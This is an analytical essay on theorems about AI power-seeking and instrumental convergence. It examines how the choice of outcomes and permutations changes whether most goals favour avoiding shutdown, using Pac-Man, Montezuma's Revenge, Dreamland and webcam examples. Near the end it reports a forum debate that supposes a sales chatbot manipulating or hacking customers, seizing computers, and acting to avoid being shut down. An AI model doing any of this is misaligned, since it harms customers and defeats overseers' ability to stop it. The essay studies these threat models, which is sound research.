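# How the choice of outcomes and permutations affects retargetability theorems about power-seeking

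## What does a retargetability theorem count?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals tend to favour the same means, such as survival or resources. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes steel have different goals, but each can better pursue its goal if it stays switched on and has electricity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the thesis in 2012. He said that attaining some instrumental values raises the chance of realising an agent's goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates a claim about what would help an agent from a claim about what the agent will do. He objects that moving from the first claim to the second needs an argument, because agents have several goals at once.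 Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he still would not rob a bank.

Thorstad thinks a growing number of theorists have tried to prove a version of the thesis because informal arguments have left many sceptics unconvinced. Most of their theorems build on one model. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) used it to prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They required only that it be retargetable, which means roughly that rearranging its goal can redirect its decisions from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In both papers, "most" refers to a count of rearranged goals.

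### From optimal policies to retargetable decisions

The 2021 paper is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal when no other policy collects more reward. If only the average reward over an endless run matters, rewards collected along the way do not affect the result, so the agent is only choosing where to settle, either in one state forever or in a recurring pattern of states.

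Turner and colleagues compared two sets of these final patterns. If the larger set contains a relabelled version of the smaller one, and the patterns outside both sets involve other states, then the larger set does at least as well as the smaller for most reward functions. Shutdown is usually modelled as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, so it counts as a single pattern among many. Avoiding it is therefore better under most reward functions.

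The probability that an action is optimal depends on the distribution from which reward functions are drawn. Drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution would make "most reward functions" precise, but another distribution could give a different answer. In the paper's running example, the agent can go left or right. Going left is optimal with probability one if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only a certain state on the left, and with probability zero if the rewarded state is on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore did not fix a distribution. They took an arbitrary reward function (or an arbitrary distribution over reward functions), listed all the variants that come from reassigning the same rewards to different states, and asked which action more of the variants favour. Someone with firm views about an agent's goals can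 still use the theorem, but its conclusion is about the variants of those goals.

At this stage "most" meant only that at least as many variants favoured the larger set as favoured the smaller. The 2021 paper ends with the open question of whether a million suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner gave an answer the same year in a post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If staying alive offers n times as many options as dying, survival is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the variants of every reward function. He mentions a case with 2 ways of ending up dead and 51 of ending up alive. The larger set can hold 25 whole copies of the smaller, so the bound is 25/26, or about 96 per cent.

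The 2022 paper proved the quantitative result in general form and extended it to agents that do not optimise. Turner has since become much more critical of the earlier work. In May 2023 he added a note to the post, calling its narrow technical claims correct but the work "practically irrelevant to alignment", arguing that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. He partly exempts the 2022 paper because it treats reward functions more realistically.

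### Three outcomes, six permutations

Turner and Tadepalli introduce the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Of these three outcomes, let A contain the ghost and B contain the cherry and the apple. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Three different numbers, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways.

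| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Outcome with most utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

An agent that picks the outcome with the most utility dies under two of the six permutations and survives under the other four. Any three distinct utilities give the same split, because each outcome gets the highest utility in exactly two permutations.

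These six rows form the *orbit* of the utility function. In general, θ denotes a parameter setting, the input that directs the decision procedure (here, the utility function). Θ denotes the set of allowed settings, and S_d the group of all permutations, or rearrangements, of d items. The orbit of θ consists of all settings φ·θ, where φ is a permutation in S_d. The orbit inside Θ includes only the variants that lie in Θ. An orbit may have fewer than d! members. For example, the utilities 10, 0, 0 have only three variants, since swapping the two zeros changes nothing.

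Now let f(B | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in B under the setting θ. Within one orbit, let N_B be the number of settings under which B is strictly more probable than A, and N_A the number under which A is strictly more probable than B. Turner and Tadepalli say that B beats A "for most" settings, with factor n, when

N_B ≥ n · N_A in the orbit of every θ in Θ.

The 2021 definition is the case n = 1. In Pac-Man the utility maximiser satisfies the inequality with n = 2.

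The word "every" makes this a strong claim, because no family of goals is exempt, however benign, as long as one considers all the permuted variants of each goal. Settings under which A and B are equally probable count for neither side, so a factor of n guarantees that B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n+1) of each orbit. A factor of 2 therefore does not guarantee that B is strictly more probable than A in two thirds of an orbit.

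The theorem also counts each member of the orbit exactly once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others, and they add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turning the count into a probability requires a distribution that gives every member of an orbit the same weight, as independent uniform draws do. Under any such distribution, the agent is at least n times as likely to have a goal that favours B as one that favours A. This last step is inferred from the definition, not quoted from either paper.

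### Retargetability and the counting proof

A decision procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B when one fixed permutation turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B. In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost and the cherry is such a permutation, since if the ghost had the most utility before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards. By Proposition 3.4 of the 2022 paper, simple retargetability gives the "most" relation with factor 1. This is because a permutation never turns two different settings into the same one, so each setting that favours A is matched with its own setting that favours B.

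No permutation can do the reverse and turn all four rows that favour survival into rows that favour death, because only two rows of the table favour death. A procedure that picks the ghost at every parameter setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A factor larger than 1 requires the agent to be retargetable in several ways that do not overlap. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure *multiply retargetable*, with factor n, when for each θ there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every setting θᴬ in the orbit of θ that favours A.

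1. Each of the permuted settings φ₁·θᴬ, …, φₙ·θᴬ favours B.
2. Each of them lies in Θ.
3. Different permutations never give the same result: if i ≠ j and θ′ also favours A and belongs to the same orbit, then φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′.

Theorem 3.6 then gives N_B ≥ n · N_A in every orbit. To prove this, let O be the set of all settings in one orbit that favour A. Applying any one of φ₁, …, φₙ to every member of O gives a shifted copy with as many members as O, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same one. By conditions 1 and 2, every copy consists of allowed settings that favour B. By condition 3, no two copies share a member. The part of the orbit that favours B therefore contains n disjoint sets, each as large as O, so it is at least n times as large as O.

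In the Pac-Man table, O is the pair of rows in which the ghost has utility 10. Swapping ghost and cherry maps these rows to the two cherry rows, and swapping ghost and apple maps them to the two apple rows. Together, these two shifted copies make up all four survival rows.

The factor of 2 can fail if the copies overlap. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision function on the same three outcomes. It favours death in three of the six arrangements and survival in the other three. Both swaps turn every death arrangement into a survival arrangement, but they produce the same three survival arrangements, so the ratio of survival to death arrangements is only 1 to 1.

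### Copies, and the options that must stay put

Checking retargetability separately for each setting would be impractical for a complicated agent. Turner and Tadepalli offer a shortcut based on the agent's options. An agent often cannot guarantee an outcome and has to choose among lotteries. With d outcomes, a lottery is a row of d probabilities, one for each outcome. If the outcomes are ordered ghost, cherry, apple, then a certain cherry is (0, 1, 0). Let C be the set of all lotteries available to the agent, and let A and B be subsets of C. Permuting the outcomes reorders the entries of each lottery.

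B contains n *copies* of A when there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. Each φᵢ swaps outcomes in pairs or leaves them fixed, maps A onto a subset Bᵢ of B, and leaves the other copies unchanged, so that φᵢ·Bⱼ = Bⱼ whenever i ≠ j. In Pac-Man, swapping ghost and cherry maps {ghost} onto {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, while swapping ghost and apple maps {ghost} onto {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. So {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {ghost}.

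Theorem A.13 covers every rule that selects from C and depends only on the number of options and the expected utility of each. If B contains n copies of A and each swap φᵢ leaves the whole set of options unchanged (φᵢ·C = C), then B beats A for most utility functions with factor n.

The argument rests on the fact that relabelling the outcomes and relabelling the utilities in the same way changes no expected utility. Write p(X | u) for the probability of choosing from X under the utility function u. Since C also stays the same, p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u). Suppose now that u favours A. Then

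p(A | φᵢ·u) = p(Bᵢ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) ≤ p(B | φᵢ·u),

so the permuted utility function φᵢ·u favours B. The inequalities at either end hold because Bᵢ is part of B, and choosing from a part is never more probable than choosing from the whole.

The redirected settings are distinct because φᵢ leaves the other copies unchanged. Suppose that u and u′ both favour A, and that φᵢ sends u to the same utility function w that φⱼ sends u′ to. Since u favours A, Bᵢ is strictly more probable than Bⱼ under w. But since u′ also favours A, Bⱼ is strictly more probable than Bᵢ under w, which is a contradiction.

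The conclusion can fail without the condition φᵢ·C = C, as a small example (from neither paper) shows. Suppose the options are a guaranteed ghost, a guaranteed cherry, and a coin flip between ghost and apple. A swap turns the ghost option into the cherry option and vice versa. If that were enough, the agent would choose each equally often across an orbit. Yet when the utilities 10, 6 and 0 are permuted over the three outcomes, a maximiser takes the cherry under three permutations, the ghost under two and the gamble under one. The counts differ because the swap also turns the gamble between ghost and apple into a gamble between cherry and apple, which the agent doesn't have. The 2021 theorem guards against the same problem by requiring that the remaining patterns involve other states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their symmetry requirement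 hard to meet.

Where the condition holds, the range of decision rules is wide. An optimal agent takes the option with the highest expected utility and an anti-optimal agent the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with expected utility (a "temperature" sets how steeply). A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. For the six Pac-Man permutations, the probabilities that Turner and Tadepalli calculate give these counts:

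| Decision rule | Survival more probable | Death more probable | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Anti-optimal | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The anti-optimal row makes sense because minimising u is the same as maximising −u. In the satisficing row, two of the three outcomes always clear the threshold. If the ghost is one of them, the satisficer dies half the time, and the permutation counts for neither side. The paper's caption says that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under all four rules, but the paper's own figures show that this is wrong for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because two permutations favour survival and none favour death, and 2 is at least twice 0. The theorem also applies to an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and to one that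 draws at random from the top fraction of its options.

### Two inputs to the theorem

None of these proofs determines what the d items are. In Pac-Man they were three ways for the game to end. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical object. In their analysis of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the items are first the five actions available to the player at the start, and later the observations the player could see on screen after 1,000 steps. The factor n depends on how many copies of A fit into B, which depends on the list of items, so splitting one item or merging two can change n.

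The other input is how S_d acts on Θ, which defines what it means to permute a setting. When the setting is a utility function over outcomes, a permutation naturally moves the numbers from one outcome to another. Later in the same analysis, the setting is instead a list of four weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the permutations shuffle those weights. An orbit then has at most 24 members, however many screens the game can show. A different group of permutations would give different orbits.

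An artificial rule from the same paper isolates the effect. The agent plays the three-outcome Pac-Man game, but its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. It goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The permutations rearrange the six numbers, so the numbers form a single orbit, and five of its six members favour survival. The outcomes are still ghost, cherry and apple, but the ratio in favour of survival has risen from 2:1 to 5:1.

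## Can redescribing the outcomes reverse the verdict?

The Pac-Man table treats death as one outcome because Turner and Tadepalli listed it as one, but they could have listed several. The player may be facing left or right and have an odd or even score when the ghost catches him, which makes four possible final screens. A utility function could value each screen differently. Listing the four screens separately doesn't change the game's rules, but the majority then favors death instead of survival.

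### Splitting and merging

The general count is short, though neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper states it in this form. Suppose A contains a outcomes and B contains b, the agent can have any one of them for certain, it has no other options, and the utilities are all different. The orbit then has (a+b)! members. If one particular outcome gets the highest utility, the remaining utilities can fall on the other outcomes in (a+b−1)! ways. Each outcome therefore comes out on top in 1/(a+b) of the orbit, and an agent that maximises utility picks from B in

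b/(a+b)

of it. In Turner's case of 2 ways of ending up dead and 51 of ending up alive, that gives 51/53, which is slightly above the 25/26 that whole copies guarantee.

Applied to different lists of Pac-Man outcomes, the formula gives different verdicts:

| Outcomes listed | a | b | Share of the orbit that favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ghost; cherry, apple | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| four ghost screens; cherry, apple | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
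| ghost; fruit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| four ghost screens; fruit | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

The agent plays the same game and maximises utility in every row, but the goals in the orbit differ. On the three-outcome list, every goal assigns the same utility to all deaths. On the six-outcome list, the orbit includes goals that assign high utility to dying with an odd score, regardless of fruit, and two thirds of the goals rank some way of dying highest.

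The figure of 1/3 assumes that the player can choose which screen to die on. If chance picks the screen, the ghost is a single option, a lottery with probability 1/4 on each screen. No swap of outcomes turns that lottery into a certain cherry, so the fruits no longer contain a copy of it and Theorem A.13 does not apply. The count now depends on the utilities. If they are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, survival is strictly better in 11/15 of the orbit, because the average of four numbers seldom beats the better of the other two. If they are 100, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, death is better whenever the 100 lands on a ghost screen, so survival is better in only 1/3 of the orbit. Letting chance pick the screen therefore isn't enough to restore the original verdict. It helps in some orbits, but the definition of "most" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit.

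### How uneven does a split have to be?

Suppose someone splits every outcome in A into s outcomes and every outcome in B into t, and the agent can still choose among all of them. The share that favours B becomes

bt/(as + bt),

so the ratio of B to A is now (b/a)·(t/s). If s = t, the extra factors cancel. Listing three versions of the ghost, three of the cherry and three of the apple still gives survival 6/9 of the orbit. An even refinement changes nothing, however fine it is.

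The verdict flips only if s/t is greater than b/a, meaning that A's outcomes are split more than b/a times as finely as B's. For Pac-Man, b/a is 2. Splitting the ghost in two but not the fruits produces a tie, and splitting it in three reduces survival's share to 2/5. If a set's outcomes are split unevenly, s or t is the average for that set. The same formula covers merging, with fractional values. For example, combining the cherry and the apple makes t equal to 1/2.

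By this test, very large ratios look safe. In their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli divide the screens a player can reach after 1,000 steps into those that require leaving the first room and those that don't. They prove that a reward maximiser tends to leave, with a factor equal to the size of the first group divided by the size of the second, rounded down. They don't compute this ratio, but it must be huge, because leaving opens up more point totals, inventories and rooms. If it were a million, a critic would have to split the screens in the second group more than a million times as finely as those in the first to reverse the verdict.

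A critic can do this with few details. Twenty independent yes-or-no details split one outcome into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and a hundred split it into more than 10³⁰. The original ratios are so large for the same reason, since they also come from multiplying possibilities together.

A critic who records twenty details in the first room but ignores the same details elsewhere needs to justify the difference. The natural rule is to record the same details everywhere, but even that can add more outcomes to one side than the other, because a detail adds outcomes only where it can vary. Suppose a coarse description leaves 10 yes-or-no details open on A's side and 30 on B's, so B leads by 2²⁰ to 1. If a finer description adds 25 open details to A's side and none to B's, A leads by 2⁵ to 1. A large ratio protects well against ordinary quibbles about where one outcome ends and another begins, but poorly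 against a new kind of detail that varies mostly on one side. Treating whole histories as outcomes is an extreme case.

Coarsening can shrink a guarantee just as drastically. When the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, all screens that show the same inventory count as one outcome. A player who stays in the first room ends with the key or with nothing. One who leaves can end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key with each of these gives three copies, so the factor that Turner and Tadepalli can prove falls to 3, though the true ratio may be higher. This smaller guarantee applies to the more realistic kind of reward. Turner and Tadepalli remark that a typical reward function over screens would look like random noise to a human, and that rewards based on items more easily train competent policies.

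### Actions against later states

The same analysis contains a complete reversal. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can jump or go up, left, right or down, where "down" leads down a ladder. Let A contain "down" and B the other four actions. Suppose each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. Swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for each other action in turn redirects the agent in four ways that do not overlap, so B is favored over A by 4 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli get the same factor for an agent that has to learn the rewards by trial and error over 100 trials.

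Now suppose that every first action except "down" is fatal. Permuting the five action rewards works as before, so the player chooses a fatal action under four fifths of the reward functions in an orbit with distinct rewards. But if the reward depends on the states he later visits, most reward functions favour staying alive, which here means going down.

The verdict reverses because moving from actions to states merges some outcomes and splits others. If all four fatal actions lead to the same death state, a goal about states cannot distinguish them, so they become one outcome. "Down" splits into all the end states that lie beyond the ladder. With ten such end states (an invented number), "down" goes from 1/5 of the orbit to 10/11. If each fatal action led to its own death state, the figure would be 10/14. With four death states and only three end states beyond the ladder, it would be 3/7,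 and the fatal actions would again have the larger share.

Turner and Tadepalli attribute the conflict to two kinds of retargetability. They write that the optimal policies in this example are retargetable across future consequences, such as the room the agent ends up in, but not across the immediate choice of action. They list retargetability over actions among the cases where the results are less worrying, and say it seems "less concerning, but also less practically useful".

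People want machines for their consequences, which is a good reason to define outcomes as states rather than actions. Someone who wants a robot to fetch a key doesn't care which motor turns first. Trainers therefore have an incentive to build machines that they can direct towards consequences, and the count over actions will mislead anyone who wants to predict what those machines do. But this doesn't settle how finely to divide the consequences. A reward function over complete states can depend on the exact position of the dust on the floor, which the robot's owner probably doesn't care about either.

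### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad reverses the verdict by changing the environment. He starts from the running example of the 2021 paper, in which the agent can enter a left room, a right room or a terminal shutdown state. Each room has two states, and the agent can move between them. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in a single step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room. The designers can make every state in Dreamland a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

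A rough bound, which is not Thorstad's, shows how fast this majority grows. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward over an endless run and can also stay put in any Dreamland state. It enters Dreamland whenever the highest reward among Dreamland's k states and the four room states lies in Dreamland. With distinct rewards, that happens in k/(k+4) of the orbit, which reaches 90 per cent at 36 states.

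Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. A defender of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then, he says, the threat isn't durable, since designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but thinks it gives up the way of counting that the argument for shutdown avoidance depends on. If a huge network of states counts for little more than a single state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

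A defender can accept that agents would enter Dreamland and reply that this requires Dreamland to have more states than everything outside it. (This reply is a reconstruction, as is the one that follows.) That is easy when the outside is two small rooms. But a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and an agent that stayed outside could also use a computer to count sheep. If the outside world has its own copy of the k sheep-counting states in addition to the four room states, Dreamland's share drops to slightly under one half. To make Dreamland attractive again, the designers would have to keep agents away from comparable computers everywhere else, which makes the fix much harder than the diagram suggests. However, the reply assumes that agents' goals distinguish the many states of the outside world as finely as the states of Dreamland.

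The defender's other option is to agree that the Dreamland states belong together but argue that we can still count outcomes. If goals typically ignore which sheep comes next but distinguish between a world full of steel and a world full of theorems, we can merge the sheep states, keep the others separate and count again, and the majority still favors survival. I think this is the better of the two replies, but it makes the conclusion depend on a claim about which differences agents' goals track, and that claim does not follow from the shape of the environment. Someone who thinks that trained agents would care about very few differences between futures could merge most of the outside world as well, and the majority for survival would shrink or vanish.

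### New options and new descriptions

Building Dreamland and listing four ghost screens instead of one both enlarge a set, but only building Dreamland changes the world, by giving the agent things to do that it couldn't do before.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) fixes a finite set of at least three possible outcomes and lets the agent face any finite decision tree that ends in them. In this framework, adding a branch to the tree changes the agent's situation but not the set of outcomes, while redescribing the outcomes changes the set but not the situation. Tarsney represents a tree by the set of lotteries it makes available, so a second branch that leads to the same lottery as the first does not change how the tree is represented.

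To model ignorance about an agent's final goals, Tarsney assumes that all permutations of a utility function are equally likely, which turns the count into a probability. A Pac-Man player with such a random goal survives with probability 2/3 on the three-outcome list and 1/3 on the six-outcome list. Tarsney takes the set of outcomes as given, so his symmetry assumption gives no reason to prefer one list over the other.

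Even when the added options are real, they can increase the share of permutations that favour a kind of outcome without making it much more likely. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Half of the permutations favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the permutations would favour a crime. Yet the extra opportunities hardly raise the chance that he would have become a criminal, because nobody assigned his values by shuffling them. Tarsney's assumption would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about how Thorstad came by his values. Thorstad objects that we know more than that about people and about agents trained in reasonably well-chosen environments.

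### When the duplicates are worth the same

Suppose now that the list contains four ghost screens but every goal values them equally. An optimal agent behaves exactly as it did before. It dies if the ghost has the highest utility and survives if a fruit does, however many times the ghost appears on the list. (The one exception is an agent that breaks ties at random, since the extra entries act like extra lottery tickets.)

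A Boltzmann agent, by contrast, picks each entry on the list with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the entry's utility and T is the temperature. If the ghost, the cherry and the apple all have the same utility, the agent picks the ghost with probability 1/3. Listing the ghost four times raises that probability to 4/6. Four equal entries have the same effect as one entry with T·ln 4 more utility. At temperature 1 this bonus is about 1.39, which has little effect when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 but a large effect when they are close together.

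The next table covers the six ways to assign three utilities to ghost, cherry and apple. All four ghost screens receive the ghost's utility. Each cell gives the number of assignments under which survival is more probable, death is more probable, and the two are equally probable.

| Decision rule | Utilities | Ghost listed once | Ghost listed four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10, 5, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
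| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 10, 5, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 10, 5, 0 | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 4, 0 |

Listing an outcome more than once can be enough to reverse the verdict for a Boltzmann agent if the outcomes have similar utilities, and for a satisficer even if their utilities are quite different. If only the ghost and one fruit meet the satisficer's threshold, listing the ghost four times raises the probability of death from 1/2 to 4/5. Turner and Tadepalli's guarantee is the same for all these decision rules while the list of outcomes is fixed, but changing the list affects the rules differently.

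Economists know this effect as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally well. A standard model of choice, the multinomial logit, predicts that she drives half the time. If a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour, the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted share of driving falls from one half to one third. A sensible forecast would leave driving at one half and split the other half between the two buses. The logit has the same formula as the Boltzmann rule, and both go wrong because the relative probability of any two options does not depend on what else is on the list, even if another option is a near-copy of one of them.

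The usual remedy is to group the buses, modelling the choice between car and bus first and the colour afterwards. Grouping the ghost screens in the same way would bring the ghost's share back to 1/3 when all utilities are equal. But the formula doesn't determine which entries belong together, so whoever applies the remedy has to decide. One can look for evidence in what commuters do when the blue bus arrives, or in how a machine chooses. A defender may argue that the agent's encoding rules out arbitrary splits. Still, a program that draws at random from six entries, four of them fatal, will die more often than one that draws from three entries with one fatal, even if its designers regard the four deaths as the same.

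## What happens when the outcomes are whole histories?

Recording everything that happens on every path avoids describing some outcomes in more detail than others, as with the four ghost screens and two fruits. An agent might well also care how it reaches an ending. If the histories record only what the agent sees, survival has an enormous majority. Including what the agent does can remove that majority altogether.

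### One tree, three kinds of goal

In a made-up example, an agent with two buttons and a lamp acts for three steps. At the first step, button 1 switches the agent off for good and button 2 keeps it on. At each later step, if the agent is on, button 1 turns the lamp red and button 2 turns it blue. If the agent is off, the lamp stays dark and the buttons do nothing, but the tree still has two branches at each step, one for each button.

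A utility function over *final states* depends only on whether the lamp ends up dark, red or blue. A utility function over *observation histories* depends on the whole sequence of what the agent sees. Switching off allows one such sequence, dark throughout, while staying on allows four, because the lamp can be red or blue at each of two steps. A utility function over *action-observation histories* also depends on the buttons pressed, so it can assign higher utility to darkness after pressing 1, 1, 1 than after pressing 1, 2, 1.

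With distinct utilities, the share b/(a+b) gives:

| What a goal can value | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

More steps widen the gap between the rows. With 50 steps, the first row stays the same, the second becomes 1 against 2⁴⁹, and the third is still a tie.

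### A webcam with ten thousand pixels

Turner worked out this contrast in August 2021 for a larger environment. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel, it can still flip any of the 10,000 pixels at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can produce 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, different observation histories.

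Death leads to one observation history, and a separate swap exchanges it with each of the 10¹⁹⁶ others. So for every utility function over observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of its permuted variants rate flipping the second pixel at least as highly as flipping the first. The agent doesn't have to die for the effect to appear. If the first pixel merely restricted it to two effective choices per step, it would still have 2⁴⁹ histories, and the larger set would hold about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ copies of them. (Turner gives 10¹⁸², having rounded 2⁴⁹ down before dividing.)

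Survival has a much smaller lead when rewards are attached to states instead of whole histories. Turner shrinks the image to four pixels, which leaves one observation history after death and 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹, after survival. He then lets the agent stay forever in its final state and care only about its average reward, so only the final observation counts. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a surviving agent, so 16/17 of the variants favour survival. By his own rules the figure should be 8/9, because the agent flips exactly one pixel at every step and after 50 steps can reach only the eight images that differ from the starting image in an even number of pixels.

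### Why the majority disappears

If goals can also value actions, the outcomes are action-observation histories. On the large screen, every first action leads to 10¹⁹⁶ of these, because a dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step even though the image never changes. Each history that starts with the first pixel can therefore be paired with one that starts with the second. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a utility function that strictly favours the first pixel into one that strictly favours the second, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equally many of each. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like random twitching.

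The tie depends on recording the lamp agent's actions after shutdown. If the record stopped when the agent switched off, there would be one history on that side and four on the other, and staying on would be back at 4/5. The result therefore depends on whether we define outcomes so that shutdown ends the list of actions or only makes later actions useless.

Turner's argument also needs a deterministic environment, because swapping outcomes cannot always turn one lottery into another. A commenter gave an example in which flipping one pixel brings up one of two coloured lights at random and flipping another brings up one of three. No permutation turns two chances of 1/2 into three chances of 1/3. Turner accepted that his theorems don't cover every case of this kind. He expected no interesting convergence for action-observation histories in random environments either, but did not prove it.

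Moreover, the tie is between two individual actions. Only one of the 10,000 possible first flips is fatal, so an agent with a randomly shuffled goal of this kind survives the first step with probability 9,999/10,000. This follows from Turner's count, though he doesn't draw the conclusion. The agent is just as likely to avoid flipping the second pixel on that step. It no longer has any special reason to avoid death, but death remains unlikely because there are many other things to do.

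### The unread blog

State-based goals can run into the same tie if the state contains a record of past actions. Turner quotes an example from the forum user ofer in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021). A student records his every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different routes that could otherwise lead back to the same state now always lead to different ones, because the blog entries differ. The network of states becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of successors, except for the final states, which the agent cannot leave.

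Turner measures a state's power roughly by the best reward an agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, identical branches give identical averages, so ofer concludes that all states have equal power. In a finite tree, this is strictly true only of states at the same depth, since an agent can reach fewer endings from a state near the end. But an agent picking its next action is comparing states at the same depth.

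Turner called the blog a strange modelling choice and said that, in general, the agent's encoding determines whether the blog belongs in the state. ofer replied that no strange choice is needed. If the state gives the position of every atom in a realistic world, different actions will leave different traces somewhere, and those traces will serve the same purpose as the blog. A security camera in a robot's room could also serve that purpose, if the recording is part of the state. Turner thought the camera was different, because a destroyed robot can no longer influence the recording, whereas an ideal log goes on listing its "actions". ofer answered that the robot could instead be shut in a box, where it would still move and leave traces. The count would then be tied again, even though the robot would be as good as dead to the rest of the world.

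### The chatbot that sells

Their disagreement became sharper when they discussed a salesperson chatbot. Suppose the chatbot's state is all the text written so far, including messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window. Every message leads to a new state, and nothing the customer does can stop the chatbot from writing more. Both men agreed that power is the same everywhere in this model, and Turner added that nothing in it is instrumentally convergent.

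ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer and take control of resources. He imagined a reward equal to the customer's total payments over time, and a message that leads the customer to start a process that seizes most of the world's computers. The chatbot would want that control because people could interfere. If it hacked a bank to produce a stream of huge payments, someone at the bank might notice and shut the system down.

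Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding, which ofer attributed to his own first comment. Turner was thinking of a model that contains only text, in which no bank exists, while ofer was thinking of an Earth-like world of atoms in which the chatbot's text appears. Clearing this up did not settle the dispute, because the world of atoms can also branch like a tree.

They still disagreed about the word "convergent". For Turner, an action is convergent when most reward functions over the states of the model favour it. A single reward function that favours taking over the world doesn't show convergence, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. ofer starts from Bostrom's "wide range" of final goals and weights each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it. He would give simpler goals more weight. The tree has no convergence in Turner's sense, but it may have plenty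 in ofer's if the goals that people actually give to chatbots are goals such as making money.

ofer then pressed the case with a device that does nothing except log every action. Anyone can add such a logger to any environment. If convergence disappeared whenever someone did so, he thought, something would be wrong with the definition. Turner accepted that on his definition it does disappear, but pointed out that the old goals still behave as before. A reward function that ignores the log favours avoiding shutdown exactly as often with the logger as without it. The logger makes room for new goals that care about the log, and most goals on the longer list are of that kind.

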